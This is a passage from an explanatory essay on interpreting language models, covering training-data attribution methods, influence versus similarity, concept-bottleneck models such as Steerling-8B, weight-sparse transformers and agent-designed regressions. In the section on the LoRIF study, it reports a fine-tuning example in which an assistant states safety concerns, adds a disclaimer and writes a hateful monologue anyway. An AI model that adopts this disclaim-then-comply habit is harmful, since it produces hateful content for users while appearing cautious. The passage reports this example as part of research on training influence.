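To test their method for predicting how leaving out training examples affects a model's loss, Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2B many times, each time leaving out a random 1% of the examples, and measured the loss on test questions. Their method's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses. Predictions from EK-FAC and another established method, TRAK, were no better than guessing.

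Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, works backwards through every step of a training run to calculate how the final loss would respond to a small change in each example's weight. It doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. Ilyas and Engstrom also kept the order of the data and all other random choices fixed. Otherwise, two runs on the same data could produce different models, and no method could trace that difference to the data. Fixing these choices, like replaying the random numbers used to generate a text, shows how this particular model would have turned out if the examples had been weighted differently.

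MAGIC's scores share some properties with coefficients. Each score belongs to a training example that people can read, and adding up the scores for any small group of examples predicts the effect of removing that group. But the predictions get worse as the group grows, and the scores apply to only one output. Scoring each new output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by measuring combinations of outputs together, which gives approximate scores for each output.

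The Gemma test covered fine-tuning but not pretraining, the much longer stage that produces most of a model's knowledge. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. One pattern was the use of words such as "anymore", which fit "I'm not playing anymore" but not "I'm playing anymore". Without the relevant sentences, the largest model's accuracy on this pattern fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

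Facts were harder to remove by filtering the training text. A model trained on Wikipedia correctly gave 20.5% of the facts that had enough support in that text, and filtering out the supporting sentences lowered this by only 3.2 percentage points. For each of the 261 facts that only the full model got right, the ten sentences with the highest influence scores were examined. Only 19% of these sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned just one.

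The scores may still have been right. The filter also removed many sentences that mentioned only one half, so the retraining can't show which kind of sentence mattered. A sentence that mentions only Paris might make "Paris" a more likely answer to questions about capitals. Removing sentences also sometimes corrected an answer. In one of the researchers' examples, removing "Warsaw" makes "Prague" the top answer for the capital of the Czech Republic, because a competing answer becomes less likely.

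In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity by fine-tuning a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on documents about made-up functions, each of which always returned the same value. The model could only have learned these values from those documents. TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when each fact appeared in one document, but fewer than 10% of the right documents when each fact appeared in 50. EK-FAC's rate fell from 70% to 45%.

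Part of the problem was the usual loss function, which multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the token that states the fact keeps only 1% of its weight. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and scored each document by its ten most influential tokens. Across six methods, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

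They also tested the change by retraining on an existing set of facts. Removing the documents that the original version of TRAK ranked highest lowered factual accuracy by 8%, compared with 40% when TRAK used the corrected loss. Some of the poor results of influence methods therefore come from how researchers calculate the scores, and better calculations can fix them.

### Influence, resemblance and matching words

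When a tool displays training texts beside an output, it may support any of three claims:

| Claim about a training text | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| It influenced the output | Training without it would have changed the output's probability |
| It resembles the output | The two have similar topics, wording or activations |
| It contains the same words | An exact passage appears in both |

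A text can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. A page that contains "Austin is the capital of Texas" may have had almost no effect on a model that was also trained on thousands of other pages stating the same fact.

The tool in *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches the trillions of tokens used to train the open model OLMo 2 for long passages that also appear word for word in the model's output. A sorted index of the training text makes the search fast enough to run while the user waits. The tool then ranks the matching documents with BM25, a formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

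An exact match proves that a passage was in the training data, which may be enough for someone investigating copying, but it doesn't prove that the model got the passage from the matching document. The lack of a match doesn't rule out copying. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. The tool did well on passages of seven tokens, but for passages longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many other programs also contained.

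Resemblance and influence often point to different documents. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) ranked 100,000 training documents for each of 100 prompts and replies, by resemblance with BM25 and by estimated influence with EK-FAC. For a version of OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters, the two top-100 lists had an average of 11 documents in common. Two random lists would share an average of 0.1, so the methods agree far more than they would by chance, but most of the documents they pick are different. For a question about opening locked doors, BM25 ranked third an irrelevant document about Scrum, a project management method, which EK-FAC ranked 9,772nd.

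Anders and colleagues estimated influence without retraining, so their study can't establish which list was more accurate. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) did retrain, but for only four test texts. Removing the training samples chosen by its influence method raised the loss on those texts more than removing the samples chosen by BM25.

Influence scores can also pick out texts on a different topic from the output. In the LoRIF study, Li and colleagues found a fine-tuning example in which a user asked for a hateful monologue, presented as fiction. The assistant noted safety concerns, added a disclaimer and wrote the monologue anyway. This example ranked first by influence for many other sensitive requests, including one about the psychological effects of verbal abuse. A search for similar activations instead returned examples on the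 same topics as the requests.

Li and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a general habit of adding a disclaimer and then complying. To check the scores, they used a quicker test than retraining. They trained the finished model a little more on an example and measured whether the output became more likely. They also searched specifically for cases where the methods disagreed, so this case may not be typical.

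Steerling-8B, a model built to route its predictions through named concepts, also comes with a way to search its training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that it can "retrieve similar training data" for an output. They also write that the model "attributes" its output to training data, which a reader could easily take to mean that the retrieved texts caused the output, but similarity alone can't establish causation.

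### Why the list of causes is rarely short

Training data can explain things that a prompt can't. Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt shows that the answer "Austin" depended on the city. It doesn't show why the model connects Dallas with Texas, or Texas with Austin, because those connections were already in the parameters. Nothing in an English prompt explains why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian. Anthropic found badly translated training examples that probably explain the Russian replies, and developers can correct those examples.

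An unusual habit like this may come from a small set of unusual examples, but most outputs depend on far more text. If a thousand pages name Austin as the capital of Texas, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each page's influence is close to zero, even if the model would fail with all of them removed. Measuring the influence of the whole group would help, but someone has to decide which pages belong to it.

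The training texts that influence an output may include some that no reader would think to look for. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". They also report a result from *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, which looked for this kind of indirect support for 15 grammatical patterns. Retraining without the most influential sentences that didn't contain the pattern lowered accuracy more than retraining without the same number of randomly chosen sentences.

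Producing even a long list of documents takes a lot of computation. Anders and colleagues estimate that scoring a billion documents for 1,000 prompts would take about 20 days on 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips. Outsiders can't produce one if the developer keeps the training data private.

The loan model's coefficients also come from thousands of past loans. A lender wouldn't list those loans in a refusal letter and doesn't need to, because the coefficient of 0.8 sums up what they imply about missed payments. A language model's parameters sum up its training data too, but a reader couldn't use them in the same way.

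## Can a language model be built so that its outputs break down into named parts?

The methods so far all try to explain a model that nobody designed to be explained. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against this where the consequences are serious, as in criminal justice and healthcare, because adding explanations to an opaque model is likely to keep bad practices going. Rudin recommends using models that are interpretable in the first place. A lender following this advice would use something like the loan model, whose coefficients are the reasons for its decisions.

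*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that high-stakes decisions ever need an opaque model. The usual objection is that interpretable models are less accurate, and a wrong decision is still wrong when its reasons are clear. The paper answers that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. The Rashomon effect gives the paper's position some support, because if many models fit the data about equally well, one of them may be simple.

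The reply is much stronger when the output is text. Anyone could read the word weights of the log-linear model described earlier, but that model would write gibberish. Developers who want fluent text therefore have to keep a large network and redesign part of it to be readable. Barbiero and colleagues, however, call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability an artefact of model design, and report that language models built on their theory match equivalent opaque ones.

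### A layer of concepts

A concept bottleneck is a layer of named quantities between a model's input and its output. Koh and colleagues proposed it for classification in 2020, and Madsen and colleagues use a version of it in a language model. Their model produces a logit in four steps:

1. The transformer reads the text and computes the list of numbers h, as any transformer does.
2. A small network turns h into a value between 0 and 1 for each concept, such as 0.9 for "Texas".
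3. Each concept has a fixed list of numbers, as long as h. The model multiplies each list by the concept's value and adds up the results, plus a remainder for whatever the concepts miss.
4. The output layer turns this sum into logits.

The last two steps only multiply by fixed numbers and add, so each logit splits up exactly:

logit of y = Σ cᵢ × βᵢ(y) + remainder(y)

Here cᵢ is the value of concept i in the current context. βᵢ(y) is calculated from two fixed lists of numbers, one for the concept and one for the token y, by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. Because both lists are fixed, βᵢ(y) is the same for every prompt, like the 0.8 for missed payments.

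Suppose a model has only three concepts and reads "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". With invented numbers, the logits of two possible answers might be:

| Concept | Value | Coefficient for "Austin" | Contribution | Coefficient for "Houston" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.9 | 3.0 | +2.7 | 3.0 | +2.7 |
| State capitals | 0.8 | 2.5 | +2.0 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Sports | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 | 1.0 | +0.1 |
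| Remainder | | | +0.4 | | +0.6 |
| Total | | | 5.0 | | 3.0 |

"Austin" is exp(2.0), or about 7.4, times as likely as "Houston". "Texas" makes the largest contribution to the logit of "Austin", but it adds the same amount to the logit of "Houston", so it doesn't explain why "Austin" is more likely. "State capitals" favors "Austin" by 2.4, and the other two rows reduce the lead to 2.0. If the value of "state capitals" fell to zero, the totals would be 3.0 for "Austin" and 3.4 for "Houston", making "Houston" more likely. A reader can calculate this from the table without running the model again.

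### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs described a full-sized model of this kind, Steerling-8B, in August 2026. It has 8 billion parameters, about 4% of them in the concept module, and 33,732 named concepts. It was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on another 150 billion with more math and code.

Before training, the researchers had another language model tag 44 million passages with short descriptions. They grouped the 14 million different tags by meaning, had the language model name each group, and merged the duplicates. Another model then labeled all the training text with these concepts. Steerling's concepts therefore had names before the model was trained, whereas people have to label a sparse autoencoder's features after training.

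To check the names, nine people rated whether lists of words typical of 100 concepts each formed a recognizable concept. They judged that the words did in 55% of ratings and didn't in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, the automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, and names written by people scored 3.50. The names therefore seem to describe the labeled passages reasonably well, but this doesn't show that they also describe what the trained model computes.

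Steerling's base model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with about 58% for six open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The gap was wider for the version trained to follow instructions, which averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with about 45% for five similar models. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the concepts on performance, because the models also differ in their training data and compute.

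For a fairer test, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept module on the same data. As compute increased, the loss fell slightly faster in the models with the module, so there was no sign that the module reduced performance more at larger scales. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that part of this trend is misleading. In the smallest models, the concept module made up about 89% of the parameters, which hurt their performance and made the later improvement look steeper.

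Steerling also differs from ordinary next-token predictors because it is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in blanks. To write, it starts with a block of 64 blanks, repeatedly fills the one it is most confident about, and then moves on to the next block. The smaller tests also included autoregressive (next-token) models, whose concept measures improved with compute too. But the largest compute budget in those tests was about 1/250 of what Steerling used, so nobody has yet shown that the method works equally well in a large autoregressive model.

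Training with blanks helps with importance scores for words in the prompt, because it gives Steerling a familiar way to represent a missing word. Madsen and colleagues use the blank as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, but this only partly solves the baseline problem because it also uses points partway between a blank and a word.

Guide Labs has a commercial interest in these results. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, June 2026) announced what it called the first inherently interpretable AI platform, built on Steerling-8B.

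### How much of a prediction has a name?

According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, "every prediction must go through concepts" in this design. But the company's release announcement, *Steerling-8B*, lists three routes: the named concepts, about 100,000 other concepts that the model learned without labels, and a remainder.

The sum is exact because Madsen and colleagues define the remainder as h minus everything the concepts supply. Adding it back always gives h, so the model would assign the same probabilities if someone skipped the concept module. The sum would be exact even with 33,732 random lists of numbers in place of the concepts. The important question is how much of the prediction is left in the remainder. Training is designed to keep the remainder small by rewarding the unnamed concepts for capturing what the named ones miss, and by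 randomly removing some of the remainder so that the model can't depend on it.

To measure the result, Madsen and colleagues split each logit into a part from named concepts (N), a part from unnamed ones (U) and the remainder (R), and calculate

concept contribution = (|N| + |U|) / (|N| + |U| + |R|)

The concept contribution averaged 0.876 for the base model and 0.893 after instruction training. It includes unnamed concepts as well as named ones, so it is not the share of a prediction that people can understand. If N is 1, U is 6 and R is 1, for example, the concept contribution is 7/8, or 0.875, although only an eighth comes from named concepts. Madsen and colleagues report only the combined figure, so the named share could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 90%. For any one token, the model can use up to 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed ones.

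The measure also covers only one logit at a time, so it counts contributions like that of "Texas", which raised the logits of both answers equally. A share of the difference between the two logits would be more informative.

Removing the remainder makes the concept contribution 1 by definition, but it also makes the model less accurate. Madsen and colleagues tried this with a model of about 1.5 billion parameters on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings to a text. Accuracy leveled off at about 31% without the remainder and 36% with it. Guessing would get 25%, so removing the remainder eliminated almost half of the model's advantage over chance. A model that keeps the remainder is not fully interpretable by the standard of Barbiero and colleagues, which says that holding the concepts fixed should also hold the output fixed.

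Some of the unnamed concepts may make sense to people, and Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents a sample of 50. That sample can't establish how many of the 101,196 have a clear meaning, and naming them after training has the same difficulties as labeling sparse features.

Named and unnamed concepts can also overlap. If a named concept and an unnamed one carry the same information, the division of credit between them is arbitrary, as it was between this month's debt ratio and last month's. Training penalizes this overlap, but Steerling's overlap score (lower is better) rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training.

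### When a label leaves something out

Even a named concept may carry information that its name doesn't suggest, a problem known as concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labeled "sports" that also encodes gender. Suppose a model screens job applicants, and "sports" adds 1.5 to the logit of "reject". The explanation is arithmetically correct, since removing the concept would lower the logit by 1.5, but a rejected applicant who read it wouldn't learn that gender had played a part.

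Leakage is possible because a concept's value can be any number between 0 and 1. A model could give "sports" a value of 0.71 in texts about men and 0.74 in otherwise similar texts about women, and both would look like ordinary mentions of sports. If the difference helps predict the next token, training encourages it.

To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues replaced some of the model's own concept values with the correct labels during training. In a test on a smaller model, they compared doing this half the time with phasing it out. A language model scored how well each concept's name matched the tokens it promoted most, on a scale up to 5, where 3 means a partial match with many unrelated tokens and 4 means a good match with a little noise. The average score was about 3.7 when the labels stayed and 2.6 when they were phased out. Steerling had to learn to work without labels eventually, because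 a user's prompt has none, but its final score was still 3.81.

That test would probably miss the leak in the "sports" example, because the concept might promote "football" and "coach", as its name suggests, even though its value also depended on gender.

Another measure checks whether the right concepts are active in each passage. Steerling's error on it is 0.002. A low error is easy to get because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. If a passage has eight labels, ignoring its text and giving every concept the same probability of 8/33,732 also produces an error of about 0.002.

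Better evidence that the names mean something comes from changing the concepts. Madsen and colleagues strengthened 72 randomly chosen concepts, one at a time, while the model wrote. A language model rated how clearly each concept appeared in the text and how well the text read, both from 0 to 2. Before mid-training, which included practice at responding to such changes, the scores were:

| Method | Concept present | Quality of text |
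|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Strengthening the concept inside the model | 1.07 | 0.97 |

After mid-training, the scores for strengthening a concept rose to 1.25 and 1.06. The concepts therefore affect the text in roughly the way their names suggest, which a probe can't establish. But asking for a topic in the prompt still gave better writing than strengthening a concept.

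### Who fills in the form?

A concept bottleneck names some of the values that a transformer's output layer uses, but the model's earlier layers still compute those values. In the Dallas example, the table starts with a value of 0.9 for "Texas" and doesn't show how the model got from "Dallas" to that value. Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" would change the concept values, but we would have to run the model again to find out by how much.

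The coefficients are therefore real, but they apply to concepts rather than to the words of the prompt, and they have no standard errors.

The vocabulary limits the explanation too. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts mostly describe the content of passages, and 38% of the concepts belong to science. Topics can show what a sentence is about, but they are less helpful for following an argument. A list containing "Texas" and "state capitals" doesn't show whether the model worked out the answer in steps or had memorized it. To find out, someone would still have to trace the computation inside the transformer.

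### Setting most of the weights to zero

Gao and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), tried to make that computation easier to trace. They forced most of a transformer's weights to zero during training, so each part of the network connected to only a few others. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of several simple tasks.

These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones Gao and colleagues found in ordinary, dense transformers that predicted text about equally well. When they removed a circuit while keeping the rest of the network, performance on the task dropped severely, so the model needed those parts. But a circuit has no single correct size, because they could make one as accurate as they liked by including more connections.

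*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models have a meaning individually, a much larger fraction than in dense models. It also concluded that a large fraction of all the parameters can be explained, but that count includes the zeros, which are easy to explain because they do nothing.

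Like a coefficient, an interpretable weight is a fixed number that applies to every prompt. But it connects two parts inside the network rather than a word and an output. Explaining why a model wrote "Austin" would mean following many such weights through several layers, with activations that change with the text.

Sparsity also makes models less capable. The 2026 paper describes its sparse models as retaining "some language modeling capability", and the ones it tested were trained on computer code and simple stories, which are less varied than a chatbot's training data. To work around this, Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with simple conversions between their activations. Researchers could then study the dense model through the sparse one, but their explanations would be only as good as the match between the two.

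### Having a language model write the regression

For many decisions, a language model can write a small statistical model that makes the decision in its place. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (May 2026), Singh, Tan and colleagues had the coding agents Claude Code and Codex invent new kinds of regression. Each agent edited a program, tested it and tried to improve it, usually for 50 to 200 rounds.

The agents aimed to predict well on 65 datasets and to make each fitted model print a description clear enough for a language model, GPT-4o, to answer questions about that model. The questions included which input mattered most, what the fitted model would predict for a given case, and which input value would lead to a given prediction.

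Singh and colleagues ranked all the models by accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. TabPFN, an opaque model, ranked 0.16, but GPT-4o correctly answered only 17% of a separate set of test questions about it. For the most readable standard models, including ordinary linear regression, GPT-4o answered up to 69% correctly, but their accuracy ranks were between 0.60 and 0.82. HingeEBM, one of the new models, ranked 0.19, and GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions about it correctly. HingeEBM was therefore close to TabPFN in accuracy and slightly more readable to GPT-4o than linear regression.

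For data in tables, this result supports Rudin's side of the argument. The accuracy ranks come from the datasets the agents used while designing the models, but Singh and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to new datasets. They used at most 1,000 rows from each dataset, and opaque models may have a larger advantage with more data.

The readability scores are harder to interpret because no people took the tests. Singh and colleagues designed the models for AI agents to read. GPT-4o might follow a description that would exhaust a loan applicant. It can also fail where a person would succeed, even at one line of school algebra. Given the equation y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01, it couldn't work out which value of one input would produce a particular result.

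Access to the new models also improved the agents' own data analysis. On 13 datasets with expert analyses for comparison, agents with the new models scored 8% to 73% higher than the same agents with standard tools. GPT-4o graded these analyses too.

A lender could use such a model to decide on loans and take the reasons for a refusal directly from it. This wouldn't explain how the language model came up with the design, but the applicant's result would depend only on the finished model, which the lender can inspect. The Rashomon effect remains, however, because the results varied a great deal between runs, even with the same agent and similar instructions.

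This approach suits decisions that turn a known set of inputs into one number, such as a price or a credit score. On the LendingClub data, language models predicted repayment less accurately than boosted trees did, so a lender may gain little by letting a language model decide. But a small regression can't translate a letter, write a summary or interpret raw text by itself. If a language model reads an applicant's letter and rates the stability of their job for the regression to use, the lender has built another concept bottleneck. The regression can show exactly how a rating of 0.7 affected the decision, but not why the rating wasn't 0.4.

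Concept bottlenecks are more useful when the output has to be text. A developer whose chatbot keeps mentioning gambling could check which concepts are contributing and weaken them without retraining the model. Using those concepts to justify medical advice to a patient would be much riskier, because they may account for only part of the answer and may carry information that their names don't suggest. Weight-sparse transformers suit researchers who want to know how a network performs a simple task and don't need it to write well.
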